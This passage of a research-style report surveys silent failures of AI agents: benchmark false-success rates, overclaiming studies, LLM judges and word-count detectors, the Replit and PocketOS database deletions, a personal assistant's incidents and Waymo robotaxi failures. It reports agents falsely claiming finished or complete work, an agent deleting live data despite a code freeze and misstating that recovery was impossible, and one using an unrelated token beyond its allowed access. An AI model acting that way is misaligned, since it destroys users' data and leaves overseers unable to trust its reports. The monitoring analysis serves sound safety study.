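To check the labels, Advani had people read 200 of the failed runs in full, half of which the patterns had labelled false success and half honest failure. The patterns agreed with the human labels on 91.5% of these runs, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. The sample left out ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of all failures. False successes make up between 36% and 56% of all failures, depending on how the ambiguous runs are counted.

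A bigger problem is that the readers could choose only among false success, honest failure and ambiguous. They could not record that the agent had succeeded and the benchmark was wrong, which does happen. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 112 tau2-bench retail runs by the model Kimi K2.6. They disagreed with the benchmark on 11 runs, and in 8 of these the agent had done the task correctly. In one example, a customer cancelled two flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark required $1,628, which included flights the customer had just cancelled.

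Agents usually report success when they have finished a task, so most of these runs wrongly marked as failures would probably count as false successes. If 8 in 112 of Advani's retail runs were wrongly marked in the same way, about 290 of the 895 retail failures were really successes. If all 290 had been counted as false successes, the correct false-success share in retail would be about 22% instead of 47%. This is only a rough bound because the audit covered a single model and few runs, but the retail figure could be far too high.

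Benchmark checks can also hide false successes by passing runs that failed. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a run that passed because the check expected an unchanged database, although the agent had transferred a customer to a human without making the two returns the customer wanted. *Veritas* (2026) similarly notes that on some tau2-bench tasks, the check gives the same result whether the agent acts correctly or does nothing.

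### Newer agents

More recent models also overstate their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, on reviewing sets of files, such as a company's payment code or mathematical proofs. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding tools. All the tasks were feasible and no tool was broken.

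The study compared each agent's report with the record of its tool calls. It counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models were no more honest about incomplete work.

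Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that covered every file missed 32%. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate work to subagents, the models covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the file sets to require thoroughness after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates also depend on a language model's judgement of whether each report disclosed the unread files, although the model had a list of those files.

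Smyth and colleagues suggest that training is one cause. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim of success gets the same reward as finishing the task and takes less work. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" create a similar incentive to guess. OpenAI has tried to counter this incentive by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

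### Whether reasoning helps

On tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In these cases, Qwen tended to write reasons why its action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Advani concludes that reasoning does not protect against false successes.

The experiments with faulty tools suggest the opposite. Agents fabricated more often when they couldn't write out their reasoning, and the only reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated least. Kaynar and colleagues count fabrications as a share of all runs with a planned fault, while Advani counts false successes as a share of failures, but this doesn't explain the conflicting results. Recalculated as a share of failures, DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate is still the lowest, at 17%, compared with 28% to 51%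 for the other three models.

Kaynar and colleagues varied only the written reasoning, whereas Advani compared different models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking differs from the other models in many ways besides its reasoning. GPT-5.2 can also reason before it answers, and it had the lowest share of any model.

The failures also differed in whether the agent could see evidence of them. An agent that receives a garbled or shortened tool result can notice the problem by reasoning about that result. An agent that has skipped a step or misread a policy often sees nothing odd in its context, and would have to look up the customer's record again to find its mistake. Reasoning therefore probably helps when the evidence of failure is already in the agent's context, but helps much less when the agent has to look for it.

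### Comparing models on different tasks

How often a model falsely reports success may also depend on the task. In a small experiment, browser agents using Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempted four web tasks 20 times each. A program then checked whether the page met a condition hidden from the agents. The table shows the number of false successes.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
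|---|---|---|
| Logging in | 0 | 0 |
| Counting elements | 18 | 20 |
| Using controls that change | 20 | 19 |
| Deleting all elements but one | 12 | 2 |

Neither model was more reliable on every task. However, a gap of one or two runs in 20 could easily be chance, so only the deletion task shows a clear difference between them. The results are consistent with gpt-oss-120b being at least as reliable as the other model on every task.

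None of the 160 runs ended with the agent reporting failure, though five ran out of steps without a conclusion. When the experimenter cut off the login session partway through a run, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. An obvious fault usually led to an honest report, as with tools that return an error message.

### Language models as judges

Deployers can rarely check every outcome against a known right answer, so they commonly use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the record of a run and assesses whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges. Each gave a verdict and a confidence rating, which together form a suspicion score.

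The measure of quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called discrimination. Here it measures how well suspicion scores separate false successes from real ones, and random scores would give 0.5.

No judge scored above 0.640 on tau2-bench with any of the prompts, which included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when it didn't see the agent's last message, and scored 0.576 when it did. The test used only about 100 runs of each kind, so differences of this size could be chance.

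The judges probably scored poorly because they believed the agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs in which the agent admitted failure. *OSReward* (2026) describes the same error in judges of computer-use agents. When these judges accept an unfinished run, it is typically because the agent claims to have finished. Lack of information seems to matter less, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.632 even when Advani gave the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions.

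Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this score is a poor measure of their ability to detect failure. The test contained only failed runs, which were either false successes or honest failures. A perfect judge asked whether the agent completed its task would therefore answer "no" every time and score 0.5.

Judges can do much better in some settings. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated support desk with scripted correct runs and inserted one fault at a time. The judge was Qwen 2.5 14B, a small, older model. When it saw only the request and the final reply, it wrongly flagged 33% of the correct runs. When it saw the whole record and had to check each step against a written procedure, it flagged none of 100 correct runs and all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. But it caught only 9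 of 50 invented promises in the reply. These promises resemble false reports of success more closely than the procedural faults do.

Stronger judges can err in the other direction, by reporting mistakes in successful runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges had to find the step where a coding agent went wrong, or answer that there was no mistake. The GPT-6 judges overlooked only 1 of 47 failed runs, while GPT-5.5 overlooked 11 and o3 overlooked 13. But the GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but a judge that flags most successful runs would save a human reviewer little time.

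### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained two simple classifiers on labelled runs to detect false success. One is a linear model and the other combines many small decision trees. Both use counts of the words and word pairs in a run, giving less weight to those that occur in most runs. The tree model takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

Detectors, like agents, can receive OOD inputs, so the table shows AUROC on tau2-bench for test runs that differ from the training runs in various ways.

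| Test runs | Linear model | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| From a model absent from training | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| On tasks absent from training | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| From a domain absent from training | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The classifiers performed about as well when the agent model was new, although the tasks in that test were still familiar. They lost most of their advantage over the best judge when moved between airline and retail tasks. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the linear model recovered to 0.83, but the tree model fell to 0.54. Training on runs from 2024 and testing on newer ones gave 0.73.

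The classifiers probably beat the judges because they were trained on thousands of labelled runs, while the judges were given none. But part of their advantage may be an artefact of how the runs were chosen, because only the false successes were selected for containing phrases like "has been" and "successfully". A classifier can therefore score higher just by detecting such phrases, and those two were its strongest predictors.

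Advani checked for this in two ways. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the score by only 0.001, and training on everything except the final message still gave a score of 0.924. These checks reduce the concern but don't remove it, because a classifier can use related words in place of the deleted ones. The scores also seem to come from random selections of runs, where a classifier can also learn which tasks agents usually fail.

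On AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on wording, the tree model reached 0.95 on unseen tasks using only the sequence of tool calls. This test also compared false successes with failures the agent reported. A deployer can already tell those apart by reading the status field, but needs a detector that separates false claims of success from true ones.

In practice, a detector would choose runs for a person to review. When the tree model flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. Advani contrasts this with 13% caught by the best judge, but the comparison is unfair. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs given to the tree model were false successes, compared with about 45% of those given to the judge. A judge that flagged 10% of its runs could therefore have caught at most about 22% of the false successes,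 even if every flag was correct.

Another experiment suggests that the detector depends heavily on the phrasing it has learned. GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, which turned them into false successes. The detector gave only 10 of the 50 a score above 50%.

### Code that passes its tests

Checking the outcome directly avoids the weaknesses of judges and classifiers, but only for the properties that the check covers. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for code that passes its tests but is insecure. They ran seven agent frameworks, all using the old model GPT-4o-mini, on tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing known vulnerabilities. Security scans flagged some of the code that passed, and a researcher reviewed the flagged code by hand. Of 1,030 valid runs, 170 (16.5%) were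 confirmed silent failures. The true number may be higher, since nobody reviewed the code that the scans cleared.

In one case, the agent had to fix a program that built a system command from a user's input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. An attacker's input would be out-of-distribution relative to those tests.

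Of the 170 failures, 48.2% left out a necessary protection, 30.6% introduced a new vulnerability, and 21.2% added a protection that was too weak. Some of the frameworks have a second copy of the model review the code, but in the confirmed cases these reviews did not stop the insecure code. A stronger model would probably write safer code and review it better, but tests with only harmless inputs would still miss any remaining vulnerabilities.

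## Replit's deleted database and a personal assistant's false reports

In the experiments described so far, researchers had planted the fault or knew the right answer, so they could count the silent failures. A company that deploys an agent usually has neither advantage. Two cases from live use are unusually well documented. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live data and then wrongly told its user that he couldn't recover it. In spring 2026, a personal assistant sent its owner a confident report about a crisis that had never happened. Its builder documented 22 silent failures, including this one.

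### How SaaStr lost its database

Replit runs a website where people build and publish software by describing it to an agent, a practice often called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app there and posted about it on X. TechTarget reported that by 17 July, the eighth day, he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and misreported a unit test (an automated check of a small piece of code).

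Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and according to the account SaaStr published, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent wiped the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It could reach this data because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and live customers, which Lemkin's team had not realized.

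Lemkin apparently discovered the loss when he returned for his next session. When he asked the agent, it confirmed that it had deleted the database. The agent also wrongly said that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces the post in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverts database changes.

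The agent wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone. This false report of failure could have done more harm than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have started again from nothing instead of trying to recover the data. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent. The rollback system and the guide did not depend on the agent, and either was enough to show that it was wrong.

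### Confirmed facts and the agent's own explanation

Much of the public evidence is screenshots of the agent's replies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed part of the story in a post on 20 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes that post and several of Lemkin's.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data during development work | Masad and Lemkin |
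| Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes | Lemkin's posts and screenshots |
| The rollback restored the data | Lemkin |
| The agent had no access to the relevant internal documentation | Masad |
| Database queries had come back empty before the deletion | The agent's reply, which SaaStr repeats |
| The agent ran a command called "npm run db:push" | The agent's reply |
| The agent "panicked instead of thinking" | The agent's reply |

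The last three rows give the usual explanation of why the agent deleted the database, and they are the weakest part of the record. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the conversation and whatever logs it can still see. When Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze, its answer repeated his question almost word for word. The same agent was wrong about the rollback. Its claim that it "panicked" can't be checked at all, unlike its statement about the command, which Replit could compare with its logs.

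If the agent did run that command, the deletion may have been a side effect. Commands with this name usually change a database's structure to match the app's code, which can drop tables that still contain data. The agent may have been trying to repair a database that seemed empty.

An empty result is ambiguous, since it can mean that there are no records, the query is wrong or the connection has failed. Only Replit could know whether an empty database during a freeze was OOD relative to its own tests.

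SaaStr also wrote that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, and some coverage mentions 4,000 fictional people alongside that claim. The Register lists those fictional records as a separate error, which Lemkin described in a video. In the exchange he posted, the agent confirmed the deletion when he asked. Public evidence that it tried to hide the deletion is therefore limited, although Lemkin had complained of fake data and false test reports beforehand. NDTV reported that Masad promised him a refund and a postmortem to determine what had happened, so Replit had not yet finished investigating.

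### What Replit changed

Masad's post announced separate databases for development and live use, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the feature while it was in beta. According to the release notes of *August 1, 2025*, Replit also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and made it easier for users to tell the two databases apart. The release notes of *September 5, 2025* describe a new plan mode, in which users can discuss future work with the agent before it starts building.

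According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the live one, which it accesses through a read-only copy. If a user removes a live database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days. The snapshots saved while the agent works include connected databases as well as code, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

Lemkin wrote his instruction in capital letters, but the agent could still fail to follow it. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if it ignores its instructions. SilentGuard works on the same principle when it withholds a suspect count.

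Publishing can still delete data, because structural changes that the agent has made to the development database carry over to the live one. Replit flags such changes, offers a trial on a copy of the live database and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends partly on how carefully the user reviews them. SaaStr also noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and by his account the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

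Keeping test and live databases separate doesn't protect the live one if an agent can find credentials for it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, explained in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent (the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched login details. It took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab confirmed the command on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and added that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. The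 backups also seemed to be gone, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy before Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. As with Replit, the explanation of the agent's motive comes from its own later statement, which was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

### A personal assistant with 4,286 tests

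Most of the failures that Wu, an independent researcher, documented in a personal assistant were harder to notice than a missing database because the assistant still seemed to be working. Wu built the assistant and has run it continuously on a single Mac since early March 2026. It connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, maintain a store of more than 1,100 notes and send digests to Wu. By June the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks that compare its code and settings with written rules every day.

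Wu wrote a full analysis of 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June. In every one, the system failed while all the automated indicators looked normal. Wu sorted them into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Quirks of the operating environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the Mac stopped at invalid characters, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
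| B. Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A function searched three places for a file that was in a fourth, then ran without its filter for five days |
| C. Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A model provider's free quota ran out, but the alert gave only "502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | Error messages became a report about a "platform crisis" |
| E. Omitted steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

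Eighteen of the 22 incidents fall outside the fabrication class, and many of them could have happened in any large collection of scripts. Even within the fabrication class, one of the four incidents involved no invention by a model. When a model call failed, a weekly review job sent leftover headings in place of a review and recorded in its status file that the model had written the review. The job wrote that line whether or not the call succeeded, so checking the file would not have revealed the failure. Like an agent's closing message, a status written by the program it describes is not an independent check.

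### How an error message became an industry report

The "platform crisis" began with one bad character:

1. A nightly job used a language model to extract noteworthy signals from about 290 notes, so that a later call could look for themes across all of them.
2. One note contained a malformed character from a web page. The program preparing the request crashed partway through writing it, and the incomplete request produced an error.
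3. A logging function printed the error to the channel from which the job collected the model's answers. The job therefore stored text such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were signals from the notes.
4. The later call asked the model to find connections in this material. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing AI models.)
5. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

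This error was explicit when it first occurred. Agents in Kraishan's trials usually recognized such errors, but they received them as results of their own tool calls. In this case, the error arrived as material to analyse, with an instruction to find meaning in it. The stored errors were probably OOD relative to the job's tests, all of which passed.

The most important repair added a single operator to the code to send diagnostic messages to a separate error channel. Wu distinguishes an incident's trigger (the bad character) from the flaw that spread it (error messages in the data channel) and from whatever hid it. Web pages will always contain more bad characters, so removing one achieves little. Wu also told the models more firmly not to invent facts, but regards such prompts as the last line of defence.

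In another incident, a monitoring program posted an alert to the chat, and the system saved it as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, Wu asked an unrelated question about the system's design. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told Wu to give a system program full access to the disk. Wu's system now removes alerts from the conversation before passing it to the model.

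### From 13 hours to 60 days

The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and noted this in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent had no information that the surrounding software reserved this file. Any text in it switched on a routine that instructed the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user got an empty reply to every message. The system now blocks the model from writing to reserved files.

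In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS was denying scheduled programs access to the disk. macOS also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. Wu rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. The tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

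Wu treats all 60 days as silent failure but elsewhere calls them a 60-day investigation, and testing the six explanations took several weeks, so the problem was known but unexplained for part of that time. The case still matters for irreversible actions, because a backup that has failed unnoticed for weeks can make a mistaken deletion permanent. Lemkin recovered his data because a working copy existed. A deployer can confirm in advance that a backup works only by doing a trial restoration.

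### Who noticed, and what the checks caught

A person looking at the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, typically by noticing that a digest looked shallow or an analysis had never arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no coding allowed.

The study leaves out bugs that unit tests caught, because they never became silent incidents, so the 70% doesn't show that people catch more failures than tests do. Wu also concedes that the figure may reflect an unusually attentive operator. When a company's agent serves thousands of customers, nobody reads all the output, and each customer sees too little of it to notice that today's digest is shallower than last week's.

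Wu has tried to automate some of this reading with a language model that criticizes the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had a bug in its file handling and reported that a text had been cut short when it hadn't.

Partway through the study, Wu audited the governance checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure at least by half for 13 of the 15 (87%). The 87% is a share of incidents, not of actual repeats that the system stopped.

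The 0% comes largely from how Wu chose the incidents, because any failure the checks had prevented would not be among them. A more informative finding is that 12 of the 15 involved something no check covered, so more checks of the existing kinds would not have helped. Wu concludes that an audit is good at preventing known failures from returning but poor at predicting new ones.

Checks can also fail silently. Wu found 67 that had been running empty code for months and passing every time, because the program looked for their instructions under the wrong name. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check and seeing the check still pass, and now tests every new check this way. In a separate exercise with 16 deliberate faults, ten of them replays of known incidents, the system caught all 16 only after Wu added checks for those it had missed at first.

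All of this comes from one system on one computer over eight weeks. Wu classified the failures with Anthropic's Claude, which also helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. Nobody independent repeated the classification, and Wu thinks other observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents count as silent. The incident reports are public, so others could check them. The study doesn't give the number of correct digests and replies, so it can't show how often the assistant failed. It also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by June, and some of those may have lasted longer than 60 days.

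## Waymo's robotaxis at dark traffic lights and flooded roads

A software agent that stops to ask a question usually causes only a short delay, but a car that stops can block an ambulance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in a dozen US cities. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of its cars stopped at dark traffic lights to request confirmation from remote staff, who fell behind because so many requests arrived at once. In San Antonio in April 2026, a Waymo car detected deep water on the road and slowed down, but still drove into it.

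### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff answer the car's questions, and the car can reject their advice. They don't steer the car or watch it continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

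The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published the following week. In a later filing to a California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests for confirmation than usual and replies slowed, so some cars waited at intersections until someone answered. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

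The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, about two per car. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so dividing the total by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. The filing also doesn't report how long the stops lasted.

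*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation, and blocked public transport in seven cases. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 156 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because city staff were too busy to record them all.

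Waymo had designed its cars to handle a single dark traffic light, and the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. However, the number of lights that were dark at once was probably OOD relative to any test that included both the cars and the remote staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault.

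The waiting cars' requests were not yet loud failures, because the staff who could help had not gotten to them. Drivers behind a stationary Waymo could see the problem but couldn't fix it.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo's account doesn't state how many requests arrived or how fast staff answered them, so the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose staff can clear 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after 30 minutes 600 requests are waiting. If staff answer them in order, a new request waits 600/40 = 15 minutes. In general, if λ requests arrive per minute and staff clear μ, then after t minutes

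requests waiting = (λ − μ)t

wait for a new request = (λ − μ)t/μ

If new requests drop to 30 a minute after half an hour, staff can keep up with them, but the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

| Minutes since the surge began | New requests per minute | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 60, then 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |
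| 60 | 30 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 90 | 30 | 0 | None |

In this model, no queue forms while fewer than 40 requests arrive each minute, which fits the uneventful early hours of the power cut. The slow recovery may help explain why the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Many cars also still had to return to their depots through the same dark intersections.

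A real backlog would stop growing sooner than the model's, because a waiting car sends no new requests and only 829 cars were in the area. But the model also leaves out how stationary cars affect traffic. Legal scholar Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first.

The order in which staff answer can therefore matter as much as their speed. If 20 of the 600 waiting cars were blocking emergency vehicles, staff could answer those 20 first, in half a minute, but some of them would wait 15 minutes if staff answered in order of arrival. Smith suspected that the industry generally sorts and assigns such requests poorly, although he was speculating about the cause of these jams. SFCTA says Waymo has since created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

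### Why requests for help arrive together

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a fallen branch. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any minute, independently of the others. Staff would receive an average of 8 requests a minute, and fewer than one minute in 10,000 would bring more than 20. A team able to handle 20 a minute would seem generously staffed.

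A power cut simultaneously raises the chance that each car in the area will send staff a request. If that chance rises to 10%, staff receive about 80 requests a minute, a surge that could not be predicted from records of ordinary days. Hiring enough people to handle it would leave most of them idle almost all the time.

The same event can also make help less available. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut disrupted mobile networks. Cars need a connection to reach remote staff, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, so it isn't clear whether the networks contributed. Some of Waymo's facilities also lost power, so it began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm. The city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day, which left its staff less time to deal with stationary cars.

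Heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 also stranded dozens of Waymos, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily judge how large a surge Waymo could handle now. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although the company had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier. They also declined to say when its capacity would increase.

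### Asking for confirmation less often

Waymo made two changes to its handling of dark traffic lights. An alert now warns its staff when requests from cars about dark lights suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut. Cars there then send fewer requests, which Waymo says lets them cross "more decisively".

Part of this change may add no risk. If a car asks for help because it can't tell whether a light is off or just hard to see, knowing about a power cut resolves that uncertainty. That information doesn't help the car judge whether an approaching driver will give way. If the update also lets cars cross when they are less certain about that, some will make mistakes that a person would have prevented. Waymo's descriptions don't make clear how much of the reduction in requests comes from better information and how much from letting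 cars proceed with less certainty.

A lower confidence threshold for acting alone can still be reasonable during a power cut. As before, the threshold is 1 − h/D, where h is the loss from asking and D is the extra loss from a mistake. If D is 10,000 units and h is 1 unit for a quick answer, the car should go ahead alone only if its confidence is above 99.99%. If the answer takes 15 minutes and the car blocks an intersection meanwhile, h might be 20 units, which lowers the threshold to 99.8%. A car with 99.9% confidence should therefore ask on an ordinary day and go ahead during a long backlog. But D may also rise in a power cut, when intersections are crowded and people are unsure whose turn it is.

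The size of the trade-off depends on how often staff correct a car. As a hypothetical example, if cars had asked for confirmation at 10% of the 7,000 crossings and staff had corrected the car in 1% of those cases, working without confirmation would have meant seven more mistakes that day. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered questions from Senator Ed Markey about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

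Staff can also give bad advice. All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but Senator Markey's office noted that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

Waymo's cars also have to recognize when a person is directing traffic, as police did at some of the dark lights in December. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall may be unrelated to the power-cut update, but a car that crosses without asking staff depends more on reading those signals correctly.

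For construction zones on freeways, by contrast, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a remedy that includes more remote help for Waymo's cars. That makes sense if only a few cars are likely to need help there at once. But the remedy did not end the problem. The other recall of November 2026 concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and California temporarily banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that month.

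### A flooded road in San Antonio

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The car apparently did not request human help. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and on 24 April its safety board decided on a recall.

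The water swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it days later, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026). Clayton's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) reported that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio about two weeks earlier.

The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that could drive without a person. According to the recall, on faster roads the cars tended to slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Better flood detection alone would not have helped, because the failure came after detection. The same was true of the language agents that noticed a warning about a tool result and answered anyway.

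The recall report leaves the field for the cause blank. The Next Web wrote that the software had no rule that made the car stop for water in its path. This is plausible, but the software may instead have weighed the water against the danger of stopping on a fast road, where a driver behind might not react in time. The depth of water is also hard to judge because it hides the road surface, and a car that stopped at every large puddle would be of little use in the rain.

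This kind of failure can be silent to the people running the service until the damage is done. Remote staff respond to requests for help and don't watch each car, so a car that drives slowly toward deep water without sending a request looks to them like any other car on a trip. A passenger might have noticed the danger, but nobody was on board.

### Limits on where and when the cars drive

Waymo's immediate response was to narrow the cars' operational design domain (ODD, not to be confused with OOD), the set of conditions a driving system is approved for. It can specify roads, areas, speeds and weather. California's motor vehicle department publishes a description of each company's domain. A condition can be inside a system's domain and still be OOD relative to training, like the rare European traffic sign mentioned earlier.

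The interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. All affected cars had it by the end of 20 April. It made the dangerous input rarer, but the recall report doesn't describe any change in how a car responds when it reaches water. The remedy could therefore work only if Waymo knew about a flood risk before a car got there. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file a description of it.

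A month after the San Antonio incident, an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo said the car had encountered a flooded road and stopped (Quartz, 2026). But it stopped too late, in water that reached almost to its headlights in footage described by Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare for bad weather, but so much rain fell so quickly that the car was stuck before any alert went out, according to CarScoops. By Waymo's controls, the car was still within its approved conditions, although the street was already under water.

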